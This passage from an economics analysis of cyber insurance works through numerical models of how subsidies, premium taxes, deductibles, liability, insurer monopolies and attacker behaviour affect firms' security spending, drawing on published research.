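A subsidy at rate s means that the firm pays only 1 − s for each dollar of protection. For the firm to choose what the planner would, the subsidy has to equal the neighbour's share of the joint saving from the last dollar:

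s = q × (1 − p) / (1 + q − 2 × q × p).

Here p is the chance of a direct breach at the socially optimal level. In the example, s is about 33 per cent. When p is small, as it is here, the formula is close to q/(1 + q), so the right subsidy depends mainly on how easily breaches spread and hardly at all on the size of the loss.

The same subsidy also leads firms to buy the right amount of insurance, at least when the premium is actuarially fair. A firm's cover affects its neighbour only if it changes the firm's protection. Once protection is at the right level and the premium reflects it, the firm and the planner want the same amount of cover.

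Subsidising part of the premium weakens a firm's incentive to spend on protection. If the government pays a third of the premium, a fully insured firm keeps only two thirds of the saving when better protection lowers that premium, so it cuts its spending on protection from 46 to about 38. A fixed grant to every firm that buys a policy would avoid this cut but leave spending at 46, since the grant doesn't depend on what the firm does to protect itself.

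Even the right subsidy achieves less than the fall in breaches suggests. The sum of each firm's spending and expected loss falls from about 76.0 when it chooses alone to 74.1 at the planner's level, a gain of 1.9 per firm. The gain is small because raising spending from 46 to 54 reduces the expected loss by only about 10. The subsidy costs the government about 18 per firm. That is a transfer, not a loss to society, but the taxes that fund it distort other choices. If this distortion did more than about 10 cents of damage per dollar raised, it would cancel the whole gain. A subsidy only on spending above some threshold would need much less public money, but the government would have to know where to set the threshold.

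Liability is an alternative that needs no public money. Ögüt and colleagues considered making a firm pay for breaches that spread from it, and found that firms then invest more than the social optimum. In this example, they would exceed it by less than 0.1. They overinvest because a firm that suffers a direct breach can no longer claim against its neighbour for the same loss. The firm ignores this saving to its neighbour, so it values its own protection a little too highly.

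### When the insurer cannot see protection

If the insurer cannot verify protection, it must charge the same premium however much the firm spends. Protection then saves the firm only the uninsured part of the loss. With half the loss insured, the firm behaves as if a breach cost it 500, and spends about 32 on protection.

| Contract | Spending on protection | Chance of a breach | Spending plus expected loss |
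|---|---|---|---|
| Planner's choice | 54 | 2.0% | 74 |
| No cover, or full cover with a premium tied to protection | 46 | 3.0% | 76 |
| Half cover, protection unseen | 32 | 6.0% | 92 |
| 80% cover, protection unseen | 13 | 15.3% | 166 |
| Full cover, protection unseen | 0 | 28.0% | 280 |

Firms stop spending on security once insurance cover reaches about 89 per cent. Moral hazard of this size costs far more than the externality. The externality lowers each firm's spending from 54 to 46, which costs it 1.9 in total, while moral hazard lowers spending from 46 to zero, which costs it 204.

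The insurer soon passes this cost on to the firm. It can't see what any one firm spends on security, but it can work out what a fully insured firm will do, so it charges the premium of 280 that it needs to break even. The firm would be better off if it could promise to protect itself and prove that it had kept the promise. Because it can't prove this, insurers sell partial cover instead, which leaves the firm with a reason to be careful.

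An imperfect ability to prove loss has the same effect, though unintentionally. Suppose a firm has full cover on paper but can document only 80 per cent of its loss. It must bear the remaining 200 itself, so it spends about 13 on protection instead of nothing. The undocumented fifth acts like a deductible, the part of a loss that a policy leaves to the policyholder. Muermann and Kunreuther (2007), in *Self-Protection and Insurance with Interdependencies*, found that limiting cover through deductibles can partly correct the underinvestment that arises when people can contaminate one another.

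Better evidence could therefore reduce protection. If improved records let the firm prove 90 per cent of its loss, its spending on protection would drop from 13 to zero. A deductible is still a better way to preserve the firm's incentive to protect itself than keeping losses hard to prove. The insurer can set the deductible at any size with that incentive in mind, and the firm knows in advance what it will have to bear, neither of which is true of unprovable losses.

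If the premium does respond to protection, the firm still spends 46 despite the same 20 per cent gap. It bears a fifth of the loss directly and pays for the other four fifths through the premium, so a dollar of protection saves it as much as before. Whether hard-to-prove losses affect security spending therefore depends on how much of the firm's protection the insurer can see.

### Why tax premiums

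A tax on insurance can make sense even when firms buy too little of it. Showing why requires adding risk aversion back into the example. Suppose firms are as cautious as the one above, with an r of 0.002, but assume for simplicity that they can prove every loss.

Competing insurers expect a firm with more cover to protect itself less, and they price each policy accordingly. The firm is then best off with cover of about 560, and it spends about 37 on protection. A planner who could see everything would choose more of both, with full cover and spending of 54.

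A planner who, like the insurer, could not see a firm's protection would also have to accept that cover weakens it. The firm and its insurer already allow for the effect on their own costs, but they ignore the neighbour, which faces more breaches when the firm is less careful. A planner who counts the neighbour's losses would therefore set cover lower still, at about 390. Each firm would then bear more of its own loss and spend about 48 on protection, and its chance of a breach would be 2.7 per cent instead of 4.6 per cent.

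A tax on premiums makes firms choose this smaller amount of cover. In the example, the tax would have to be about 85 per cent of the premium, and the government would return the revenue to firms in equal payments. The tax lowers each firm's total cost, including the money value of the risk it still bears, from about 94 to 90.

The 85 per cent rate is not a recommendation. It is high partly because these firms are very cautious and will give up cover only if it becomes much more expensive. The calculation also assumes that each firm buys from one insurer, which can limit the firm's total cover. If a firm could secretly buy more cover elsewhere, its insurer would misjudge how careful the firm would be, and the calculation would no longer hold.

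*Cyber Security Risk Management* concludes that the tax achieves "socially optimal results". In this reconstruction, that can only mean the best results a planner can achieve without observing protection. The tax raises spending to 48, not 54, and leaves more than half of each firm's loss uninsured. A single tax cannot deliver both full cover and full protection, because it strengthens protection only by reducing cover.

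### Which results depend on the exact assumptions

The conclusion that firms underinvest in protection requires only that one firm's protection reduces another's risk and that the firm is not paid for this benefit. It holds regardless of the size of the loss, the degree of caution or the competitiveness of the market. It would not hold if better protection diverted attackers to other firms, which Shim expects of attacks aimed at a particular target.

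The numbers are much more sensitive to the model's assumptions. The gap between 46 and 54 follows from assuming that every 14 dollars of spending halves the chance of a direct breach. If spending beyond 46 gave almost no further protection, firms and the planner would choose nearly the same level, even with an equally large externality.

Insurance and protection are "complements" in the sense that when one becomes slightly more attractive to a firm that already buys both, the firm also buys more of the other. A subsidy on protection, for example, leads it to buy a little more cover. It does not mean that insured firms protect themselves more than uninsured ones. In the example, the cautious firm would spend about 68 on protection if it could buy no insurance, because it fears the loss so much. Full cover at a fair and responsive premium reduces this to 46. The planner's choice also falls,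 from about 76 to 54, because a firm that no longer fears ruin needs less protection.

So insurance lowers both how much the firm protects itself and how much it should, and the difference stays at about 8. A fall in protection after firms buy insurance does not by itself show that they have become careless, because they may have stopped paying to avoid a risk that an insurer can carry more cheaply. A government that cares mainly about the number of breaches would still be disappointed. Massacci, Swierzbinski and Williams (2017), in *Cyberinsurance and Public Policy*, warn that total security investment may shrink when governments use insurance as a tool of security policy.

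Another convenient assumption is that the two firms are identical, so one subsidy rate suits both. But the same rate can be too low for a firm whose security mostly benefits others. About nine tenths of the benefit of the service provider's login system goes to its customers, and the provider itself gains only $60,000. A 33 per cent subsidy would cut the system's price from $150,000 to $100,000, so the provider still wouldn't buy it.

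La studied large networks in which some members have many more connections than others and each chooses how much to invest in security. If a penalty or tax makes each member's costs reflect the harm that member causes the others, their selfish choices also minimise the total cost. In practice, a government would have to estimate how strongly overall security responds to each member's spending, because the right penalty depends on it.

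The subsidy also requires someone to verify that firms bought the protection it was meant to fund. *Cyber Security Risk Management* mentions that outsiders in general, not only insurers, may be unable to observe this protection. If the government can observe no more than the insurer can, it cannot subsidise protection that is hidden. A premium tax, by contrast, requires only a record of premiums.

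A tax on premiums also raises protection when insurers can observe it, because the tax works like the insurer's markup. If better protection lowers a firm's premium by a dollar, the firm also saves the tax on that dollar. A government that taxed premiums because it wrongly believed insurers couldn't observe protection would therefore still increase protection, but firms would buy less insurance than they should. A subsidy would reduce protection whether or not insurers could observe it.

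### When the insurer sees part of what a firm does

Real insurers probably observe some, but not all, of what a firm does to protect itself. Suppose that when a firm improves its protection, its premium falls by only half as much as its expected claims. A fully insured firm then gets half the benefit of its own care and spends about 32, the same as it did with half cover and a premium that didn't respond to its protection. If the government could verify spending better than the insurer, it could still raise the firm's spending to 54, but it would need a subsidy of about 67 per cent instead of 33.

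Most of this middle ground resembles the case in which the insurer sees nothing. More cover weakens a firm's incentive to protect itself whenever the premium reflects less than the full change in expected claims. Claims that fail for lack of proof have a small opposite effect, the one that makes insurance and protection complements. With the same cautious firm, a 3 per cent chance of a breach and one claim in five failing, the two effects balance when the premium reflects about 96 per cent of the change. Below that, insurance and protection are substitutes. The exact figure depends on the example and would be lower for a more cautious firm, but an insurer that sees half or even three quarters of what matters would be far from the case in which it sees everything.

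An insurer can check fairly easily whether a firm has bought backup software or a stricter login system, but it is much harder to check whether staff test the backups or grant exceptions to the login rules. A premium discount or subsidy for the visible purchases will lead firms to make more of them, but may draw money and attention away from the work that insurers can't easily see. A smaller policy or a larger deductible leaves the firm bearing more of its own loss, which gives it a reason to do that work too.

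## How insurers could raise security by inspecting and pricing it

Besides paying claims, an insurer can refuse careless applicants, make certain controls a condition of cover, charge less for lower risks, warn policyholders about newly found flaws and send specialists when a breach happens. The case for treating insurers as private regulators is that they lose money when security fails, so they have a reason to do all of these things and to drop any requirement that doesn't reduce claims. A government agency doesn't lose money when it writes a useless rule. Massacci and colleagues' warning about shrinking security investment counts against this case.

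Fire insurance offers a precedent. Muermann and Kunreuther describe the factory mutuals of 19th-century New England, which inspected a factory before issuing a policy and again while it was in force. The mutuals cancelled the policies of high-risk factories and lowered premiums for factories that took precautions. Spinners Mutual insured only factories with automatic sprinklers. Another mutual, Boston Manufacturers, helped lantern makers design safer lanterns, then told its policyholders to buy only from makers that met its specifications.

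Insurers can also reduce claims by providing warnings and incident response. An insurer with thousands of policyholders sees all their claims, so it may learn before most of them that attackers are using a particular flaw. A warning costs little and may prevent many claims. Incident response, like self-insurance, reduces the size of a loss, so the insurer gets its money back through smaller claims.

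Inspection is expensive, however, and its value is limited. In the earlier example of cautious firms that could each lose 1,000, the total cost per firm was about 94 when insurers couldn't see protection, and would be 76 with full cover and a premium tied to protection. Even a perfect inspection would be worth at most 18 a year, or 1.8 per cent of the potential loss. For a firm that could lose $100,000, that is $1,800, enough for a questionnaire and perhaps an automated scan, but not for a thorough audit.

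### Premium differences and the tipping point

*Cyber Insurance as an Incentive for Internet Security* (Bolot and Lelarge, 2008) asked whether insurance could move a network from nobody investing in security to everybody investing. It added risk aversion and insurance to Kunreuther and Heal's game, in which protection removes only a firm's direct risk.

Suppose two of the cautious firms each have a 20 per cent chance of a direct breach, which has a 50 per cent chance of spreading to the other firm. Without insurance, a firm will pay up to 412 for protection if the other is protected, but only up to 266 if it isn't. If protection costs between 266 and 412, the firms face a coordination problem, because each buys it only if the other does.

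Now suppose both firms must buy full cover, and each pays a premium that would be fair if the other firm were unprotected. The next table shows how these premiums change a firm's choice.

| Arrangement | Premium if protected | Premium if unprotected | Firm invests, even alone, if protection costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | – | – | 266 |
| Compulsory cover, fair premiums | 100 | 280 | 180 |
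| Compulsory cover, with a rebate and penalty of 50 | 50 | 330 | 280 |

At fair premiums, insurance weakens the incentive to invest even though protected firms pay lower premiums, because an insured firm no longer has to worry about the loss. To correct this, Bolot and Lelarge propose premium discrimination, which means charging protected firms less than the fair premium and unprotected firms more. With a rebate and a penalty of 50 each, investing saves a firm 280, which is also the highest cost at which a planner would want both insured firms to invest.

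Bolot and Lelarge wanted everyone to be protected, which is a different goal. To make insured firms invest at any cost up to 412, the rebate and penalty would each have to be 116, and the insurer would have to pay protected firms 16 to take its policies. If protection cost between 280 and 412, the firms would then spend more on it than it saved. (Bolot and Lelarge's formula gives a combined rebate and penalty of only 20 for this purpose, not 232, because it leaves out the extra amount a cautious firm would pay to avoid a gamble.)

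A small premium difference can have a much larger effect in a larger network. Suppose 100 connected firms, all fully insured at fair premiums, each have a 10 per cent chance of a direct breach that would cost them 1,000. Each direct breach has a 10 per cent chance of spreading to any other firm. Protection costs 30 each for ten firms, 45 each for twenty and 49 each for the other seventy.

While nobody is protected, protection is worth 37 to a firm, so only the ten invest. Their investment raises the value of protection to 41 for the other firms, which isn't enough for any of them to invest. If the insurer adds 5 to the premium difference, investing is worth 46 to the twenty firms, so they invest. Protection is then worth 50 to the remaining seventy even without the extra 5, so they invest too. Once everyone is protected, protection is worth 100 to each firm, and the insurer can withdraw the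 extra 5.

Bolot and Lelarge reached their result for large networks by a heuristic argument rather than a full proof. They also looked at a star-shaped network, in which every outer firm connects only to a central hub. Protecting the hub makes protection worth more to each outer firm. But the hub has little reason to invest if many unprotected firms surround it, because one of them will almost certainly infect it. Bolot and Lelarge suggested that insurance might persuade such hubs to invest and so start a cascade of investment. Awiszus and colleagues point out that models of this kind use very simple networks because realistic ones are hard to solve.

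This works only if the insurer can tell protected firms from unprotected ones, and Bolot and Lelarge accepted that insurers would have to audit their policyholders.

Firms may also avoid the penalty by not buying the policy. In the two-firm example, an unprotected firm with an unprotected neighbour would pay up to 513 for full cover, so it would still buy at a premium of 330. But a risk-neutral firm would pay no more than 280. The many small firms that buy no cyber insurance would never face the penalty.

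### One insurer for every firm

Bolot and Lelarge did not explain why an insurer would charge anything other than a fair premium. An insurer may do so because it also insures the firms to which a breach could spread. In the service provider's case, the stricter login system would reduce expected claims by $60,000 a year from the provider and $15,000 from each customer. An insurer that covered the provider and all 40 customers would save $660,000, so it could pay $150,000 for the system and still gain $510,000. If it covered the provider and only five customers, it would save $135,000 and lose $15,000 by paying for the system.

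Hofmann (2007), in *Internalizing externalities of loss prevention through insurance monopoly*, modeled the extreme case in which every firm must buy full cover from a single insurer. In the model, firms differ only in what protection costs them. The insurer doesn't know any one firm's cost, but protected firms willingly prove that they are protected to get the lower premium. Hofmann showed that a combination of rebates and penalties can then lead firms to the socially optimal level of protection without the insurer losing money.

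In this example, each firm could lose 1,000 from a breach and faces a 20 per cent direct risk, which protection removes. The chance that a breach arrives from elsewhere is one tenth of the share of firms that are unprotected, and the cost of protection is spread evenly across firms between 0 and 400.

| | Fair premiums | Premiums that reach the social optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Share of firms protected | 47% | 72% |
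| Premium for a protected firm | 53 | 2 |
| Premium for an unprotected firm | 242 | 290 |
| Average spending plus expected loss | 197 | 186 |

The insurer breaks even in both columns. In the second, it charges unprotected firms 68 more than their expected claims and uses the money to give protected firms a rebate of 26. Hofmann acknowledged that some firms would be worse off. For example, a firm whose protection would cost 400 stays unprotected and pays 48 more than before.

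Competing insurers could not keep these premiums. A rival could offer the unprotected firms cover for 222, their expected claims, and break even. Those firms would all switch, leaving the first insurer with no money for its rebates. Premiums would return to the fair level, and the share of firms with protection would fall back to 47 per cent. An insurer that made its policyholders safer would also help its rivals, because their policyholders would face fewer breaches.

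If firms must buy insurance and only one company sells it, that company can charge whatever it likes, so Hofmann assumed that a regulator limits its profit. A monopolist also has less reason to control its costs or to innovate. Hofmann thought this mattered less in insurance than in other markets, but that is harder to accept for cyber risk, where methods of attack keep changing. A regulator could give firms the same incentive to protect themselves in a competitive market by taxing the policies of unprotected firms more heavily. Hofmann argued for a monopoly instead because an insurer usually knows more about its policyholders than a regulator does.

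Swiss buildings insurance provides some evidence. In 19 of the 26 cantons, owners must insure against fire and natural disasters with a public monopoly, while private insurers compete in the other seven. Muermann and Kunreuther cite a 1996 study by Thomas von Ungern-Sternberg, which found that the monopolies charged 70 per cent less than private insurers for very similar cover. The monopolies also spent substantially more on fire prevention and had much lower damage rates.

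Hofmann offered the monopoly model as a theoretical explanation for results like these. But the monopolies' own spending on fire prevention may have reduced damage regardless of the premiums they charged, so the comparison can't show that premium discrimination was responsible. A cantonal monopoly also insures nearly every building that a local fire could reach, whereas even a national monopoly on cyber insurance would leave out the foreign firms from which a breach could spread.

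### Deductibles and "at-fault" cover

Muermann and Kunreuther looked for corrections that would not require a monopoly. In their model, two identical firms can buy full cover at a fair premium, the insurer can observe how well each firm protects itself, and a breach at one always spreads to the other. Let p be each firm's chance of a direct breach and L its loss. When a firm lowers p slightly, it saves (1 − p) × L per unit of reduction. A planner would count twice as much, because the other firm saves the same amount. With a loss of 1,000 and p at 2 per cent, cutting p by one percentage point is worth 9.8 to the firm and 19.6 to the planner.

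As long as the premium responds to protection, a deductible doesn't change the average saving from investing in it. But a cautious firm also dislikes the uncertainty that the deductible creates. If the firm's total chance of a breach is below one half, more protection reduces that uncertainty, so the deductible leads the firm to invest more. Above one half, more protection increases the uncertainty, so the deductible leads it to invest less.

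The drawback is that the firm now bears a risk that the insurer could carry more cheaply. Muermann and Kunreuther showed that a deductible is worth this cost only if

(1 − B) × L > B × K,

where B is a firm's total chance of a breach and K measures how quickly each further reduction in p becomes more expensive. The condition holds when breaches are rare and the cost of protection does not rise too steeply.

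It does not hold in the earlier example, where every 14 dollars of spending halved the chance of a direct breach. With protection of that kind, the added risk from even a small deductible harms the firms more than the deductible benefits their neighbours. Deductibles are therefore a weak remedy for the externality when the insurer can observe firms' protection. They are more useful when it can't, because they also limit moral hazard.

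*Cyber-Insurance in Internet Security* (2012) models a single insurer that doesn't know how risky its customers are or how much effort they make. The best contracts in this model give only partial cover, and customers with more connections have larger deductibles. The paper shows that such a market can exist if customers are required to buy insurance.

A regulator would have to enforce the deductible. Each firm would prefer full cover at a fair premium, so any insurer that offered it would attract all the customers.

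"At-fault" cover pays for the losses a firm causes rather than those it suffers. Suppose each firm is liable for its own direct breach and for any breach it passes on to a neighbour that has not also been breached directly. Lowering p then saves the firm L on its own breaches and (1 − p) × L on its neighbour's. In the example, a one-point cut is worth 19.8 to the firm, slightly more than the 19.6 a planner would count. This liability rule therefore leads firms to invest slightly too much, as Ögüt and colleagues found for liability in general, whereas Muermann and Kunreuther describe at-fault cover as a partial correction.

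At-fault cover requires someone to establish where a breach began. Property insurers normally pay their policyholder regardless of who caused the damage, partly because cause is hard to prove, according to Muermann and Kunreuther. They also cite a New York case under which someone who negligently starts a fire must compensate only the owner of the building where it begins, not the owners of other buildings it reaches. An intruder can make the source of a breach even harder to establish by deleting the records of it.

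### Screening by an insurer that seeks a profit

*Designing Cyber Insurance Policies* (Khalili, Naghizadeh and Liu, 2018) studies a single profit-maximising insurer that cannot force anyone to buy. Before signing a contract, the insurer measures a firm's security effort with some error, for example by auditing the firm or scanning its network. It then offers a discount in proportion to the measured effort.

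When there is only one firm, insurance never raises its security effort above the uninsured level, however accurate the screening. Ehrlich and Becker had found that insurance could raise or lower protection. The findings differ because the single-firm result assumes that more effort always makes losses less variable as well as smaller on average. An uninsured firm puts in effort partly to make its losses more predictable, which it no longer needs to do once it is insured.

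Without insurance, two connected firms underinvest in security, and an insurer can profit by correcting this. It offers each firm a discount for more effort and assures it that the other firm has accepted a similar contract. Khalili and colleagues call this "selling commitment". If the firms are risk-neutral, both invest in security at the socially optimal level, although a risk-neutral firm on its own would have no reason to buy insurance.

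Security rises, but the insurer keeps the entire gain and may take even more. If one firm refuses the contract, the insurer can offer the other generous cover that requires little effort on security. The firm that refused is then less safe than it would be without the insurer. To avoid this, both firms accept contracts that leave them, taken together, no better off than without insurance, and possibly worse off.

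If the firms are risk-averse, insurance also weakens their incentive to invest effort in security, so security rises only if each firm's effort protects the others enough. In one example with two identical firms and perfect screening, the condition that Khalili and colleagues derive implies that a unit of one firm's effort must protect the other firm as much as about 0.38 units of that other firm's own effort. With ten firms, 0.04 units would be enough.

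If screening reveals nothing, insurance never improves security and generally worsens it. Khalili and colleagues calculated how accurate screening must be to guarantee an improvement. In the two-firm example, the typical error could be no more than about 5 per cent of a firm's effort. Less accurate screening might still improve security, but they could not guarantee it.

A risk-averse insurer encourages policyholders to put more effort into security when their losses are more closely correlated, because it fears many claims at once. A risk-neutral insurer offers the same contracts regardless of the correlation.

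Screening before the contract starts can't show what a firm does afterwards. In *Modeling and pricing cybersecurity insurance with information asymmetry*, Hu, Ren and Zhang (2026) modelled a monopoly insurer that cannot observe a firm's security effort after signing. In their model, firms are either high-risk or low-risk, and the size of a loss varies. The insurer never learns a firm's type, but the firm may know it before signing, find out afterwards or never know.

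Hu and colleagues found that premium discounts encourage firms to put effort into security, while generous cover discourages it. Well-protected neighbours also discourage it, because a firm can rely on their effort. Adverse selection arises when a firm knows its type before signing. Moral hazard matters more when the firm learns its type later, because it can then adjust its effort under the contract. The discount depends on information available before the contract, such as past claims and audits, so a firm that becomes careless after signing keeps its discount until the policy ends unless the insurer inspects it again.

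### Insuring a provider together with its customers

An insurer may not need to cover a whole market if it can cover the firms that depend on one provider. Khalili, Liu and Romanosky studied this option in *Embracing and Controlling Risk Dependency in Cyber-insurance Policy Underwriting*, using a real insurer's price list. The insurer sets a base premium according to a firm's size, then multiplies it by factors for industry, deductible and other features. For example, a technology provider with $6 million in revenue has a base premium of $7,500 and pays $15,878 for $2.5 million of cover with two optional extras. A customer's premium depends on whether it uses outside providers, but not on how secure those providers are.

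In the paper's main example, a large provider has one large customer, and each has a base premium of $52,000. A breach at the provider has a 50 per cent chance of interrupting the customer's business. The insurer offers the provider a discount for better security and chooses the discount that maximises its own expected profit. The table gives the results under the paper's first assumption about how security affects risk.

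| Who insures the customer | Discount for the provider | Provider's chance of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $15,900 | 0.30% |
| Another insurer, which sometimes recovers its costs from the provider's insurer | $16,400 | 0.29% |
| The provider's insurer | $19,600 | 0.24% |

Insuring both the provider and the customer leads to the largest discount and the lowest risk, because the insurer saves on two sets of claims. The insurer earns nearly $38,000 if it takes the customer into account when setting the discount, about $1,000 more than if it does not. If it insured only the customer, it would earn about $8,000 and could not offer the provider a discount. The best discount rises with the number of customers.

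These gains are modest. Without a discount, the provider's chance of a breach would be 5 per cent, so almost all of the improvement happens even when the insurer ignores the customer. The numbers also depend on an assumed relationship between security and risk, which Khalili and colleagues call "somewhat arbitrary" because they had no public data to estimate it from.

The discount may also be too small to pay for the extra security. Khalili and colleagues calculated that, for a provider with a base premium of $7,500, a typical discount of $2,625 would pay for about a week and a half of a security specialist's time. Their model leaves out the cost of improving security and assumes that the provider makes the improvement in return for the discount.

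The insurer might not keep its savings for long, either. If it paid for the service provider's $150,000 login system, each customer would cost $15,000 a year less to insure. When their policies came up for renewal, a rival could cut their premiums by that amount without having paid for the system.

Covering the provider and all its customers also increases accumulation risk. One breach would cost the insurer $22 million, compared with $2 million if it covered only the provider. If access to the additional $20 million cost 3 per cent a year, the insurer would pay $600,000, more than the $510,000 it would gain from the login system. Khalili and colleagues assume that the insurer considers only its expected profit, so their comparison leaves out this cost.

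## Whether underinvestment is the general rule

The argument so far that firms underinvest depends on breaches that spread from one firm to another, and its models hold the attacker's behaviour fixed. But when one firm improves its security, attackers can move on to a weaker firm, in which case the improvement harms others, or give up, in which case it helps everyone.

### When protection diverts the attacker

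Suppose an attacker will attack one of two firms this year, and a successful attack costs the victim 1,000. An attack succeeds 40 per cent of the time against an unprotected firm and 30 per cent against a protected one. The attacker can see which firms have protection and picks the weaker one, or picks at random if they are equal. Protection costs each firm that buys it 100, and a breach at one firm does not spread to the other.

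| Who invests | Expected cost to A | Expected cost to B |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 250 | 250 |
| Only A | 100 | 400 |
| Only B | 400 | 100 |
| Neither | 200 | 200 |

Each firm is better off investing whatever the other does, so both invest. Each then has an expected cost of 250, compared with 200 if neither invested, because protection lowers each firm's expected loss by 50 but costs 100. This is a prisoner's dilemma, as in part of Kunreuther and Heal's game, except that these firms would gain by agreeing to spend less. A planner would have both invest only if protection cost less than 50, while each firm will buy it at any price up to 200.

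Shim (2012), in *An Analysis of Information Security Management Strategies*, concludes that firms underinvest against untargeted attacks and overinvest against targeted ones. Untargeted attacks, such as worms and spyware, hit any vulnerable machine they reach, so one firm's protection also helps the firms connected to it. In a targeted attack, such as hacking into a chosen company, the attacker can switch to a weaker victim. In Shim's model of targeted attacks, a firm's protection works better if the firm spends more than its rival and worse if it spends less. When two identical firms spend the same amount, this rivalry makes neither safer, but it increases what each would gain from spending another dollar, so both overinvest.

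Protection diverts attacks to other targets only if attackers can see it. Shim mentions Lojack, a tracking device hidden in some cars. Thieves can't tell which cars have one, so it also protects owners who never bought it. An attacker can often tell from outside that a firm's server lacks a patch, but can less easily find out how closely the firm's staff watch for intruders. Patching may therefore divert more attacks than monitoring.

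Shim finds that insurance at a fair premium lowers security spending against both types of attack, because an insured firm no longer pays extra to avoid the risk of a loss. This reduces overinvestment. Suppose the two firms above are as cautious as those in the earlier examples, and protection costs 270. Without insurance, each would pay at least 298 for protection, so both invest. With full insurance, protection would lower a firm's premium by at most 250, so neither invests, which is also what a planner would choose.

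Shim's other conclusion, that insurance makes underinvestment worse, is less well supported. Insurance lowers security spending, but it also lowers the amount a planner would choose, and in the earlier model of two connected firms the gap between those amounts stayed the same. Shim's result also relies on an approximation suited to losses that are small compared with a firm's wealth. When a firm could lose most of its wealth, insurance can raise protection, as it did for the $12 million firm with a 40 per cent chance of a loss.

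Shim suggests that subsidising insurance against untargeted attacks would also raise security, because insurance and protection are complements. In the earlier model, however, a premium subsidy reduced spending on protection.

There is little evidence for or against Shim's theory. In a thesis, Shim tested it on Korean business surveys from 2007 and 2008, and found that firms experiencing targeted attacks invested less in security and bought less insurance than firms experiencing untargeted ones. Shim presents this as support, but the theory predicts that firms facing targeted attacks will invest more and buy at least as much insurance. The surveys don't refute the theory either, since weak security may have attracted the targeted attacks.

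### Attackers who choose where to enter a network

Diversion and contagion can occur together. *Network security and contagion* (Acemoglu, Malekian and Ozdaglar, 2016) models an attacker who infects one firm in a network, and the infection then spreads along the network's connections. Each firm chooses q, the probability that it is immune, so its chance of infection is (1 − q) × R, where R is the chance that the infection reaches it. Like the vaccine in the earlier comparison, immunity protects a firm against both direct attacks and infected neighbours.

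If the attack begins at a random firm, a firm with well-protected neighbours has less reason to invest. Its investment depends on how well it is shielded by gatekeepers, the firms an infection must pass through to get from one part of the network to another, although it should depend on how well the firm shields others. If all firms occupy the same position in the network, they always underinvest against random attacks.

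In an uneven network, some firms may spend too much on security even when attacks are random. *Strategic Investment in Protection in Networked Systems* (2015) describes Acemoglu and colleagues' model as allowing both underinvestment and overinvestment, whether attacks are random or targeted. For example, a firm behind a poorly protected gatekeeper could overspend by buying protection it would not need if the gatekeeper invested enough in its own security.

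Acemoglu and colleagues then consider a strategic attacker, who sees every firm's protection and enters where the expected number of infections is highest. By investing, a firm can now push the attack to another part of the network, which makes other firms more likely targets, so they want to invest more too. Even firms in identical positions may then invest too much or too little.

Whether firms underinvest or overinvest depends partly on how easily a breach spreads. Suppose that a successful attack on either firm in the diversion example can also spread to the other, however well the other is protected.

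| Chance that a breach spreads | Each firm invests, whatever the other does, if the cost is below | A planner has both invest if the cost is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 200 | 50 |
| 30% | 140 | 65 |
| 60% | 80 | 80 |
| 90% | 20 | 95 |

A firm gains little by pushing an attacker towards a neighbour if the breach is likely to spread back to it. With a 90 per cent chance of spread and a cost of 60, a planner would protect both firms, but each will invest only if it expects the other to. The firms again face a coordination problem, and both may end up unprotected. De Witte, Frasca and Overvest (2019), in *Protecting shared information in networks*, found a similar pattern among agents who share confidential information. When the attacker is strategic, these agents overinvest if sharing is rare and underinvest if it is common.

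In the service provider's case, diversion reverses the usual result only if nearly all the prevented breaches happen elsewhere instead. The stricter login system saves the provider and its customers $660,000 a year, of which the provider gets $60,000. Suppose a share d of the breaches it prevents happen instead at similar providers with as many customers. The system's value to everyone falls to (1 − d) × $660,000, while its value to the provider stays at $60,000. The provider still undervalues the system unless d is above 91 per cent, and a planner would still buy it for $150,000 unless d is above 77 per cent. But if a breach harms only the firm that suffers it, any diversion makes the firm overvalue its protection.

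Counts of attacks by type do not reveal d. Massacci and colleagues cite Verizon figures from 2016 in which only 247 of 64,199 incidents were cyber-espionage, and argue that large-scale attacks are the main commercial risk. But Baksy and Caratelli (2026), in *Cyber Risk in General Equilibrium*, report that about 89 per cent of recorded attacks on private US firms from 2014 to 2023 had a financial motive, and attackers who want money have a reason to compare victims. Many attacks also combine the two types. As Shim points out, attackers may spread malware indiscriminately and then choose which infected systems to break into.

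### When attackers can give up

In *Cyberinsurance and Public Policy*, attackers respond to better security by leaving the market. Each attacker pays a cost C to launch a campaign and cannot choose its victims, because it does not know who will click on a malicious link. Only the first attacker to break into a firm gets the reward, R. If n attackers target each firm and the chance that one of them succeeds is σ, each attacker expects to earn R × σ / n per firm. New attackers enter until this falls to C.

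Better security lowers σ, so some attackers leave, and every firm becomes safer. No single firm has much effect on the number of attackers, so each ignores this benefit and underinvests, even if it has no connection to any other firm. The model gives the opposite result from Shim's model of targeted attacks, though attackers respond to security in both. Massacci and colleagues argue that hackers can leave crime more easily than burglars, since a security engineer can switch between working on malicious and legitimate software.

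The paper's numerical example uses σ = e^(−0.035x) × √n, where x is a firm's security spending. A breach costs the firm 110, and the attacker's reward is twice the cost of a campaign. If one firm spends one unit more, its risk falls by about 3.5 per cent, but if all firms do, attackers also leave and the risk falls by about 7 per cent. The results below come from solving the model with these values and the paper's measure of caution. Total cost includes the premium or, for uninsured firms, the money value of the risk they bear.

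| Arrangement | Security spending | Chance of a breach | Total cost per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | 33 | 20% | 67 |
| Fair insurance | 29 | 26% | 58 |
| Monopoly insurer, by the paper's formula | 23 | 41% | 83 |
| Planner, with fair insurance | 39 | 13% | 53 |

Fair insurance lowers security spending from 33 to 29 and increases the number of attackers by 30 per cent. Firms are nonetheless better off, because they no longer bear a risk they would pay a lot to avoid. Insurance lowers security spending only if that spending is effective enough relative to firms' caution and certain other conditions hold. Massacci and colleagues expect these conditions to hold in most plausible cases.

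A monopoly insurer can do much more harm. It can charge whatever a firm would pay to avoid being uninsured, and that amount rises when more attackers are active. Because weak security attracts attackers, the insurer gains by requiring little protection. In the example, it requires firms to spend only 23 on protection and charges a premium of 60, which leaves them worse off than if insurance did not exist. *Cyberinsurance and Public Policy* calls this the "insurance trap". A firm that drops its policy still faces the attackers drawn by other firms' weak security.

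The size of this effect depends on what a firm does after refusing the policy. The paper's formula assumes that the firm keeps spending only 23, but the text describes a firm that chooses its best level of protection. In that case, the monopolist in this example requires spending of 29, the same amount firms choose under fair insurance. Firms still lose from the monopoly, because their total cost is 70 instead of the 67 they would pay without insurance. But the insurer no longer has a reason to require less protection than firms would choose in a competitive market.

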